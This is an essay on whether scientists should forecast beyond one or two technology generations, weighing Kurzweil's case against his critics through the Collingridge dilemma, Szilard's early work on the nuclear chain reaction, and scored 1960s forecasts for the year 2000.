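# Whether scientists should plan beyond one or two technology generations when anticipating far-future risks

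## The argument for looking further ahead

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and methods will be able to do, and when. Companies forecast to choose products, governments to plan power stations and armies, and scientists to decide what is worth trying. Each must choose a horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks, measured in years or technology generations. A technology generation is the period in which one main technical approach or product family is in use before a markedly better one replaces it. Its length varies greatly between fields. Mobile phone networks have moved to a new generation about every ten years since the 1980s, while a nuclear power station may run on its original design for forty years or more.

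Most working scientists will discuss their current experiment and the next instrument, but they tend to say little about 2050. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil thinks this habit now fails the public. Critics answer that distant forecasts are mostly unreliable, draw money and attention away from existing problems, and can push policy in a bad direction. The disagreement matters in practice because some protections take decades to build, and someone has to decide when to start.

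### Kurzweil's four steps

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, made the argument in a few sentences near the start of a long book about accelerating technology. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. Scientists learn to be sceptical, to speak cautiously about current research, and to "rarely speculate beyond the current generation of scientific pursuit."
2. That habit did little harm while a generation of technology lasted longer than a human generation, which is roughly 25 to 30 years.
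3. A generation of technology now lasts only a few years.
4. So scientists who stop at the current generation leave society unprepared for changes that most living people will see.

Kurzweil had quantified step 3 a little earlier. *Planning A Head* (2003) is a letter to Scientific American, whose editors had doubted his predictions about joining brains to machines. Kurzweil replied that he and the editors were thinking about different periods. He wrote that a technology generation then lasted five to eight years and that the pace of change was doubling every decade, so the next three decades would hold about a dozen generations. He argued that the public was entitled to informed opinion about the next 20 to 30 years.

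If technology generations stay at five to eight years, the next thirty years will still hold four to six of them, so a scientist who looks one generation ahead misses most of that period. Kurzweil's figure of a dozen depends on his assumption that the rate of progress keeps doubling, which gives about twelve generations if they start at eight years and about twenty if they start at five. That assumption is part of his larger model of exponential progress, which many people reject, but the argument for looking further ahead doesn't need it.

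Steps 3 and 4 are weaker. Step 3 describes an average, so by Kurzweil's own reasoning the old habit should still be adequate in a field where a generation lasts forty years. More seriously, step 4 follows only if looking further ahead gives people something they can use, and Kurzweil leaves that premise out. If forecasts beyond the next generation are no better than guesses, hearing them doesn't leave anyone better prepared.

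The astronomer Martin Rees drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same acceleration in an essay for Edge, an online magazine. Medieval masons could work on cathedrals that would take a century to finish because they expected no drastic change within a lifetime. People now expect the next century to be drastically different, so the period over which they can sensibly plan "has got shorter rather than longer". Short technology generations therefore make looking far ahead both more necessary and less reliable, and Kurzweil's argument covers only the first effect.

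### Scientist's pessimism and the human genome

Kurzweil used the term "scientist's pessimism" for the worst form of the habit of looking only one or two technology generations ahead. He wrote that researchers are so absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem that they lose sight of where their field is going and judge future work by present tools. One of his examples is the internet in the mid-1980s. It seemed minor, with only tens of thousands of nodes, but that number was doubling every year, a rate that would multiply it by about a thousand in ten years.

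Kurzweil's best-known example is the human genome, the complete sequence of human DNA. By his account, biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could read it in fifteen years. They had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, and even with reasonable advances they expected the rest to take a century or more. The disagreement is about how fast output would grow. At a constant pace, the work would take ten thousand years. To finish in a century, output has to grow by about 7 per cent a year, and to finish in fifteen years it has to grow by about 80 per cent. The sceptics in Kurzweil's version expected tools to improve, but greatly underestimated how much.

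*Notes from a Revolution*, an account in Issues in Science and Technology of how the project began, attributes the hundred-year estimate to the Nobel laureate David Baltimore in the mid-1980s. It adds that the estimate would have been about right if the technology had stayed at its 1985 level. Assuming that the technology would not improve is a different mistake from the one Kurzweil describes, and the two sets of figures agree only if a funded project would have worked a hundred times faster than the biochemists did in their year. Kurzweil is still right about the main point, because the century of work took about fifteen years, in good part thanks to automated sequencing machines that Applied Biosystems developed and that did not exist when Congress first funded the project in 1988.

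By 1990, however, many opponents of the Human Genome Project were objecting to its cost and value. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the United States calling the project "a waste of national resources". Behind the campaign was a fear that the project would reduce grants for individual laboratories. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg argued that so little of the genome codes for proteins that the full sequence would reveal little for its cost. In protest letters from that spring, which the National Human Genome Research Institute has published, a biologist at Johns Hopkins questioned the project's "real value", and another writer wanted the money to go to graduate students. Some of these views look mistaken now, but they are not examples of scientist's pessimism, because someone could hold them and still expect the sequence to arrive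 on schedule.

Perhaps the most useful part of the story is how the supporters dealt with the missing technology. According to Time's *The Gene Hunt*, some critics had objected that nobody had the tools to do the job in a reasonable time, and opinion turned after a February 1988 report from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The report proposed mapping the important regions first and reading the whole sequence later, as better technology became available. This let the planners look about fifteen years ahead, beyond the machines they had, without predicting which machine would come next. If the new sequencers had come late, biologists would still have had the maps. Baltimore, who had said "I shiver at the thought" in 1986, came to support the project in this form.

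It is one case, of course, and Kurzweil picked it knowing how it had ended.

### What the caution protects

Scientists have decent reasons for keeping quiet about 2050. Colleagues can check a claim about the next instrument within a few years, while the person who made it is still around to answer for it. They can't hold scientists to account in this way for claims about the middle of the century, and if the profession rewarded such claims, scientists would soon make many of them.

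A failed alarm can also make people less willing to listen to those who later raise the same subject with better evidence. Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, remarks that population growth gets too little discussion today, and suggests that this is perhaps partly because the doom-laden forecasts of the late 1960s, by Paul Ehrlich and others, proved wrong. Rees also names other causes, such as the association with eugenics, but the effect of the failed forecasts is plausible.

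The public's money is also at stake. Kurzweil concedes that people sometimes recognise an exponential trend but expect it to move faster than it does, as in the railway frenzy of the 1830s and the internet share bubble of 1997 to 2000. In both cases the enthusiasts were right that the technology would spread, but investors who believed them at the wrong moment still lost heavily.

### Feasibility, timing and preparation

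"Looking ahead" can mean three things, and Kurzweil shifts between them in his argument. The first is claiming that people can build something under the known laws of physics, without saying when. The second is forecasting when they will build it. The third is deciding to spend effort now preparing for something that may never come.

People easily mistake evidence that a technology is feasible for evidence of when it will arrive. At a 2003 conference marking fifty years since the discovery of DNA's structure, James Watson, one of its discoverers, predicted that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that researchers had already managed this in mice by blocking a gene, and that drugs for humans would be available in five to ten years. The mouse results were good evidence that such a drug was feasible but poor evidence of when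 it would arrive, and none reached patients in the time Kurzweil allowed. Semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in 2021, works by making people want to eat less.

Much of the criticism of Kurzweil is likewise about dates. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that machines would not reach human-level intelligence by 2045 because the necessary software would not be ready. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the steps of his argument. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date in his later book. A reader can agree with Allen about the date and still think human-level machine intelligence is possible and worth preparing for.

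Kurzweil describes a debate on molecular manufacturing, the idea of building objects molecule by molecule, in which a Nobel laureate dismissed safety concerns because self-replicating devices were a hundred years off. Kurzweil replied that progress was accelerating, so those hundred years of progress would take only twenty-five. Both treated the date as enough to settle whether anyone should worry, but the answer also depends on lead time, which is how long it takes to put a protection in place once people decide to build it. If a danger is *T* years away and the protection has a lead time of *L* years, work has to begin within *T* − *L* years. If the danger is a hundred years off and the lead time is ten years, work can wait up to ninety years, but if both are twenty-five years, it has to begin immediately. The shortest useful planning horizon for protection is therefore the lead time, whether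 that spans five technology generations or half of one.

Preparing for a danger also does not require believing that it will arrive. Rees, discussing economists who favour early action on climate change, describes such spending as an insurance premium against the worst case. In the simplest version, a premium *c* is worth paying when *c* < *p* × *S*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster and *S* is the loss that the protection would prevent. A 2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion justifies spending up to $2 billion to prevent it, though in 98 cases out of 100 the money will look wasted afterwards. A forecast that "failed" may therefore still have been a good reason to prepare. But the formula is easy to abuse, which makes the critics' worry about misdirected policy a fair one. For a technology that does not exist yet, *p* is usually a guess, and with a large enough *S* almost any guess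 will justify almost any expense.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People who agree to prepare for a technology's risks must still decide when to act, and the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. The problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is that by the time people know a technology's effects, it is no longer easy to change. The philosopher Croy retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 manufacturers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing course would mean changing roads, suburbs, fuel supply and much else that has grown up around the car.

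Both sides of the argument about horizons can cite Collingridge's dilemma. Kurzweil's side can argue that by the time the evidence is in, the easy opportunities to act have gone. His critics can ask what a far-sighted committee in 1908 would have done with its foresight. Collingridge was closer to the critics. He thought early prediction hopeless and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily.

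The car also counts against Kurzweil's step 2. Petrol cars have been in use for more than a century, so they are a single technology generation that has lasted much longer than a human one. On Kurzweil's account, looking a short way ahead should have served society well enough, but the harms built up within that one generation. This suggests that scientists should compare how quickly a technology becomes hard to change with how quickly its harms appear, rather than count generations.

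According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge's signs that a technology will be hard to change included long lead time, large unit size, heavy capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise building systems and the US space shuttle. He also noticed that a forecast can help make itself true. Energy planners who feared a shortage assumed generous growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". It makes old forecasts harder to score, since a correct prediction may show only that powerful people acted on it.

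Croy argues convincingly that the advice to stay flexible cannot replace foresight. Flexibility costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer has to predict how frequent and how severe mistakes are likely to be. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee smog, it was equally impossible to budget for monitoring it. Croy's solution is that knowledge comes in degrees. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could say far more about its consequences than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908.

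A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, examines which risks people have managed well. These include dangers from new technologies that work through familiar mechanisms. A new industrial process may be hard to understand, but its pollutants obey known chemistry, and regulators have been able to deal with them, though usually late. The hard cases include dangers with a newly identified cause and those that depend on how people and institutions respond to an invention. So a long horizon can be reasonable for one question about a technology and hopeless for another. Governments require stores of radioactive waste to stay secure for ten thousand years, yet, as Rees observes, they cannot plan the rest of energy policy thirty years ahead. The waste is easier to plan for because its decay follows a known law, while energy policy depends on what people will want and invent.

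### Dertouzos's reply

The most direct reply to Kurzweil came from Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT. It began with a column against Joy (2000), who had warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endangered humanity, and wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Dertouzos answered in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that people can seldom tell where a technology is going. In 1963, for example, engineers built time-shared computers to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. In 1970 the US defence research agency backed the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been their purpose. Dertouzos added that people could not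 agree even in hindsight whether the car had been a good thing. He concluded that they should wait to see whether the supposed dangers were more than imaginary.

Kurzweil also opposed giving up research, but he wrote in to object, and the magazine printed his letter with Dertouzos's reply in January 2001 as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil called the point about unforeseen uses irrelevant, because nobody has to anticipate every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen. Dertouzos answered that exponential growth was "half the story". He argued that transistors multiply, but the people who use them have had the same basic needs for thousands of years, and word processors have not produced better writing than Socrates or Descartes did. He also objected to wild ideas "paraded in front of a lay population as inevitable, or even likely",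 and held that nobody knew whether machine intelligence would come.

Dertouzos's remark about human needs counts against Kurzweil's claim that better machines will transform human life, which is a large part of Kurzweil's book but not one of the four steps. Dertouzos did not dispute that scientists are cautious, and he thought they should be, at least in public. Nor did he dispute that the old habit suited slower times. He granted that chips would keep improving for a while, and his remark about human needs does not affect the length of a technology generation.

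The main damage is to step 4's unstated premise that looking further ahead produces something people can use. The time-sharing and Arpanet stories are good evidence that inventors misjudge how their inventions will be used. But uses depend on how people respond, which is the hardest thing to foresee anyway. The risk from Kurzweil's pathogen is easier to foresee. Doctors know how infectious disease spreads, and seeing that the risk grows as more people become able to make a dangerous virus doesn't require a theory of future society.

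Dertouzos answered that too, but with the least convincing of his arguments. He argued that the balance of good and evil uses follows the balance of good and evil people, which stays about constant. Suppose it does, and that one person in a million would release a pathogen if able to. If a thousand people can make one, the chance that any of them would release it is about one in a thousand. If ten million can, we should expect about ten people to release one, even though the proportion of evil people is the same.

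Dertouzos's advice to wait until a danger is imminent has a similar gap, because it works only if protections can be set up within the warning period. If nobody knows whether machine intelligence will come, the length of any warning is also unknown. Most of the protections that Kurzweil proposed, and that Dertouzos accepted as partial remedies, take years to set up. These protections are ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight, technical defences that work like an immune system, and computer-assisted surveillance.

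## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in the autumn of 1933, nearly twelve years before the atomic bomb. Most other physicists saw the possibility only in early 1939, after chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split, which gave them about six and a half years' warning. People who want scientists to look further ahead like to cite Szilard, and his story suits their case because it begins with the leading nuclear physicist of the day dismissing atomic power.

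### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. The next day, The Times reported his view that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at atoms. A proton that struck a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, so very few protons reached a nucleus, and the apparatus used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford also had reason to correct the press. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, a newspaper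 called Reynolds's had cited him as its authority for announcing that splitting the atom might give mankind 160 times as much electrical power.

But Rutherford claimed more than the experiments showed. A footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes a biography in which Rutherford says of controlling atomic energy for commercial use, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". He was right about proton beams, but "ever" covers every possible method. Szilard objected, as The New York Review of Books tells it, that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. James Chadwick had discovered a better tool, the neutron, in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. By 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome was firing neutrons at uranium. If a technology generation here means the most promising way of breaking into the nucleus, it lasted about two years. Taken at face value,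 Rutherford's remark is a better example of Kurzweil's "scientist's pessimism" than the human genome is.

But Rutherford may not have meant it. Backreaction quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared the release of this energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's claim goes further, because someone can fear a weapon and still sincerely doubt that anybody will build it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford looked ahead and chose to keep quiet, which is not the failing Kurzweil describes, though it left the public just as unprepared. The policy would also have backfired, because his remark set Szilard to work.

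### How a chain reaction grows

Szilard had never worked in nuclear physics. By his own account, he was thinking about Rutherford's speech as he crossed Southampton Row in London when the idea of a chain reaction came to him. (The historian Richard Rhodes dates this to 12 September, while BBC's *A Point of View* dates it to early October.) Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could strike two more nuclei, and the reaction would spread without a beam to drive it.

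Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another. One neutron leads to *k*ⁿ neutrons after *n* rounds. If *k* is 2, there are 1,024 after ten rounds, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady level. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 350 after ten rounds and about 120 after twenty, and the reaction dies out.

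An element can release two neutrons per reaction and still have a *k* below 1, because some neutrons escape through the surface of the material and nuclei absorb others without reacting. A larger lump loses a smaller share through its surface, which is why Szilard specified a "sufficiently large mass". The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is now called the critical mass.

### The 1934 patents

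All this was a feasibility claim with a hole in the middle, because nobody knew of an element that behaved in the required way. Several other pieces were also missing in September 1933:

| What was missing | Who supplied it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial radioactivity, a convenient sign that a particle has changed a nucleus | Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Early 1934 |
| Fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus by a neutron | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch supplying the theory | December 1938 to January 1939 |
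| Evidence that fission releases more than one neutron | Teams in Paris and New York | March and April 1939 |
| A working chain reaction | Fermi, Szilard and colleagues in Chicago | December 1942 |

Szilard began applying for patents anyway, in March 1934. His favourite element was beryllium. An error in the published mass of helium made it look as though a beryllium nucleus could break into lighter pieces and a neutron, releasing energy. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, examined the chain-reaction patent on the blog Restricted Data and calculated that the beryllium reaction would have consumed energy. In another scheme, carbon and beryllium exchanged single and double neutrons. Each reaction would have set off only one more, so *k* could never have exceeded 1. The scheme also depended on a double neutron that nobody had observed.

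Szilard did once name the right element, uranium, in an early draft headed *Transmutation of chemical elements*. The draft lists uranium and thorium among the elements that might sustain a chain reaction. But he chose them because their natural radioactivity showed that they were unstable, and he did not know that their nuclei could split. He later removed the passage.

Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that physicists who ignored it in 1934 acted sensibly. A reader of the blog objected that double neutrons were respectable speculation, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. Wellerstein accepted that, but still thought it odd to seek a patent on a process that required them.

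Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Wellerstein suspects another motive. In 2014 he told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that a secret filing obliged military and technical officials to examine the idea, and that Szilard hoped they would pay for research, though they didn't. Grace later wrote a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015) leaves his motive open and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

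Szilard also wanted to test all ninety-two elements one by one, and estimated that £2,000 would be enough. The physicist Patrick Blackett warned him that he would have no luck "with such fantastic ideas in England". Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. Szilard continued on a small scale for four more years, until his own experiments ruled out another candidate, indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn discovered fission in Berlin that month.

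### Ten weeks in 1939

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and reasoned that the two fragments of a uranium nucleus would have excess neutrons. This was an easy step by then, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news. Before fission was discovered, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

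Szilard wanted to keep any further results from Germany. His colleague Isidor Rabi took the suggestion to Fermi, who was now in New York, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Pressed for a reason, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both meant to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The insurance reasoning that Rees applies to climate change favours Szilard's argument even at Fermi's 10 per cent, provided that secrecy would have prevented some harm.

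In one afternoon on 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons coming from uranium, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed not to publish on chain reactions, but Joliot-Curie declined. His team's papers appeared in Nature on 18 March and 22 April, and the second reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission (the modern figure is 2.5). The New York group then published as well, partly because Rabi wrongly believed that its results had already leaked to Illinois. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed immediately.

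Hahn's paper had appeared on 6 January, ten weeks before Joliot-Curie's first. Szilard faced a fast-moving case of the Collingridge dilemma. Until January he had no evidence that could persuade other physicists to keep quiet, and after March there was much less left to hide. Secrecy required every capable laboratory to agree, and arranging that took longer than ten weeks. Szilard could in principle have started building an agreement in 1934, but he would have been asking physicists to censor themselves over a reaction that nobody had found, in elements that mostly turned out to be the wrong ones.

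### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. In the familiar account, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Wellerstein and Grace both give it much less credit. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which promised $6,000 for materials. From the end of June 1939 until the following spring, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history, records that even the results from spring 1940, after work resumed, had not definitely proved or disproved that a chain reaction was possible.

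The decisive push came from Britain. In March 1940 two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote six pages on the feasibility of an atomic weapon. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) notes that most people still assumed such a weapon was far beyond what anyone could build. In 1941 a British committee concluded that the United States could build one and sent a report, which the chairman of the American committee filed away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask what had happened to it. He and others won over Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and Bush took control of the work and sped it up. Ord puts American spending at $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed if Einstein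 had never signed any letters.

In late 1942 Bush also forecast that production would begin about two years later, around the start of 1945, at a cost of $400 million. The first bombs were ready in mid-July 1945, roughly six months later than he expected, and the cost was $2 billion, five times his estimate. Wellerstein calls the closeness of the date something of a coincidence, because the project did not follow the path Bush had in mind.

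### What the early start gained

Szilard's five years of thinking gave him some practical advantages. In 1934, he and Chalmers, a hospital physicist, discovered while studying beryllium that radium makes it give off slow neutrons. Szilard needed such a source in March 1939, and Fermi's experiment worked poorly until Fermi borrowed Szilard's. Wellerstein thinks nobody was better prepared to see what fission meant. But the advantage in time was small. Others had the idea within about a week of the news of fission, and Joliot-Curie's first paper came out fifteen days after Szilard's experiment.

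The secrecy campaign lasted longer, and Grace reports that Wellerstein considers it Szilard's most important contribution. It failed in 1939, but it got physicists used to checking papers for military value before publication. Journals adopted the practice, then civilian agencies and finally the army. The practice worked for plutonium. Its discoverers wrote to the Physical Review after finding it in December 1940, but the details were not published until after the war, according to a review in Inference. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much, since Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

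The £2,000 might have paid for a patient search through the elements that found the spare neutrons several years early, since Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Wellerstein is doubtful, partly because Szilard was better at ideas than at experiments. The sum looks trivial as an insurance premium, but it would have paid for knowledge of the danger, not protection against it. According to Physics World, Szilard was later glad that he had not pursued the search in Britain, because Germany might then have had the bomb first. His neglected warning may therefore have done less harm than a successful one, which complicates using him as a model.

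During the war Szilard, Bush and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also expected that one country's bomb would drive others to build their own. Bush pressed the US secretary of war to plan for international control before any rival had the weapon, and in September 1945 he warned President Truman of "a secret arms race on atomic energy". They were right, even though the way governments respond to an invention is usually the hard part to predict. Earlier arms races probably made this one easier to foresee. Many officials took international control seriously until relations with the Soviet Union broke down.

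### The selection problem

People remember Szilard because he turned out to be right. Wellerstein suggested to Grace that a visionary may simply be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Suppose that a hundred scientists in the 1930s each warned of some speculative danger, and that two of them were right. Later writers would tell only the stories of those two, so every warning in the history books would be correct, although the true success rate was 2 per cent. We therefore can't use Szilard's case to estimate how often far-sighted warnings come true. That requires collecting forecasts regardless of how they turned out, as systematic studies of forecast accuracy try to do.

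The same selection affects which sceptics are remembered. Rutherford's remark is famous because events contradicted it, and hardly anyone collects cases where an eminent scientist dismissed an idea that came to nothing.

One person's successes can also overshadow his errors. Szilard was wrong about beryllium and indium, and in 1939 he and Fermi believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a colleague showed them their mistake. Szilard's memoirs, dictated long after Hiroshima, admit these errors but dwell more fondly on his successes. He moved his savings out of Germany in 1930, and he told a friend that he would stay in England until one year before the war; he left about twenty months before it began. Wells also had a mixed record. His novel put the atomic war in 1956, only eleven years after the real bombs, but followed it with a world government.

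Although this case was picked for its success, it can still show how much a correct warning achieves, because the selection favours Szilard. He was right that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb and that war with Germany was coming. Yet his patent had no effect, his secrecy agreement broke down within weeks and his letter probably did not speed up the bomb's development. Most warnings start with weaker evidence than Szilard had in 1939, and there is little reason to expect them to do better unless some institution is ready to act on them.

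## Forecasts of the year 2000 and the accuracy of long-range forecasts

Two lists of forecasts from the 1960s cover the year 2000 and beyond, and both still include the forecasts that failed. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected the expectations of 82 people about the next fifty years. Three years later, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

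### The Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer did their study for RAND, the original research arm of the US Air Force. They argued that governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, and that these plans depended on somebody's guess about the future, so it was better to gather the guesses systematically from experts. This argument is more modest than Kurzweil's and easier to defend, because the forecasts only have to be more reliable than the casual guesses planners would otherwise use.

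Their technique, called Delphi, dates from the late 1940s, and by RAND's own later account hundreds of published studies went on to use it. The experts never meet, so that an eloquent speaker, a famous name or a visible majority can't sway the rest. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel went through these steps:

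1. The members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, every member spread 100 per cent of probability over a series of periods, the last of them after 2013. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance, then took the median of those years and the range that held the middle half of them.
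3. They told the panel where opinion agreed. On disputed items, they asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it.
4. They passed the majority view and the dissenters' reasons back to the panel, and everyone answered again.

Two of the items show how opinion moved. The table gives the median year, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
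|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread and accepted use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The forecast about genes was good. In 2000 French doctors reported that they had corrected an inherited immune disorder by adding a working gene to children's bone marrow cells. The dissenters on the panel had expected this to come later or never, because they assumed doctors would have to treat the embryo and could not reach it. Like Rutherford, they had a sound objection to one method but applied it to all methods.

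Over the whole study, repeating a question typically shrank the middle range of answers to about five-eighths of its original width. But a panel can converge on a wrong answer. The automation panel estimated when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. Between the third and fourth questionnaires, the middle range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, and the median moved from 1995 to 1990. No machine could do it by 2000, so the last round left the panel in closer agreement but further from the truth. Gordon and Helmer also clarified the wording between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence came from the feedback.

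### What the RAND panels expected

The panels were roughly right that by 1984 surgeons would routinely transplant organs and satellites would relay messages around the world. They also expected a permanent base on the Moon by then. They thought that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars, and the world would have fusion power, regional weather control and a universal language developed through automated communication.

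Gordon and Helmer attributed the space specialists' close agreement about the next fifteen years to the firm timetable they were working to. But that timetable depended on government funding, and the United States cut its space budget heavily after reaching the Moon. The specialists' agreement was therefore much better evidence of the programme's plans than of what it would do.

The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion by 2100. The world had about 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected it to happen too soon. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's figures were well below a simple continuation of past growth. In the early 1960s the population was growing by about 2 per cent a year. Continuing that rate from the 3.1 billion of 1963 gives about 6.4 billion in 2000, which is much closer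 to the actual figure than the panel's forecast. But the same rate gives more than 46 billion in 2100, while the United Nations now expects about 10 billion, which is much closer to the panel's 8 billion.

Gordon and Helmer also measured how disagreement grew as the predicted dates got further away. If the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*, a range about as wide as the horizon itself. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years away, that range would be 1988 to 2024.

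One panel member objected that a published forecast can change the outcome, as in Collingridge's hedging circle. Gordon and Helmer showed that an honest forecast is still logically possible. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after forecasters announce that its probability is *x*. They need to announce a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose that an event would have a 90 per cent chance if nobody expected it, and that each percentage point in the announcement lowers the chance by half a point. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.9 − 0.5*x*, and an announcement of 60 per cent would be correct. However, to use the formula a forecaster must know how people will react to the announcement, which is usually harder to predict than the technology.

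### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn became known at RAND as a nuclear strategist, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which moved into long-range studies. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Wiener, looked 33 years ahead and listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel score the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges from industry and universities rated each item independently on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through 3 for something that might still happen, to 5 for "What were they thinking?" An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent passed.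 The futurist Andy Hines later marked the list alone, trying to be strict, and found that 49 per cent of the items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close.

The best-rated items included cheap high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but no more than about half in any other field. The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone in the 1960s who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

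Albright attributes the accuracy of the computing and communication forecasts to trends that were already steady in 1967 and continued, with capability rising and cost falling. This matters for Kurzweil's argument and for Rees's reply to it. Between 1967 and 2000, computing went from mainframes through minicomputers and personal computers to machines on the internet, about four technology generations of roughly eight years each, while airliners changed far less. If short generations by themselves made the distant future unpredictable, computing should have had the worst record on the list, but it had the best. Kahn and Wiener could foresee cheap computing without knowing which machines would provide it.

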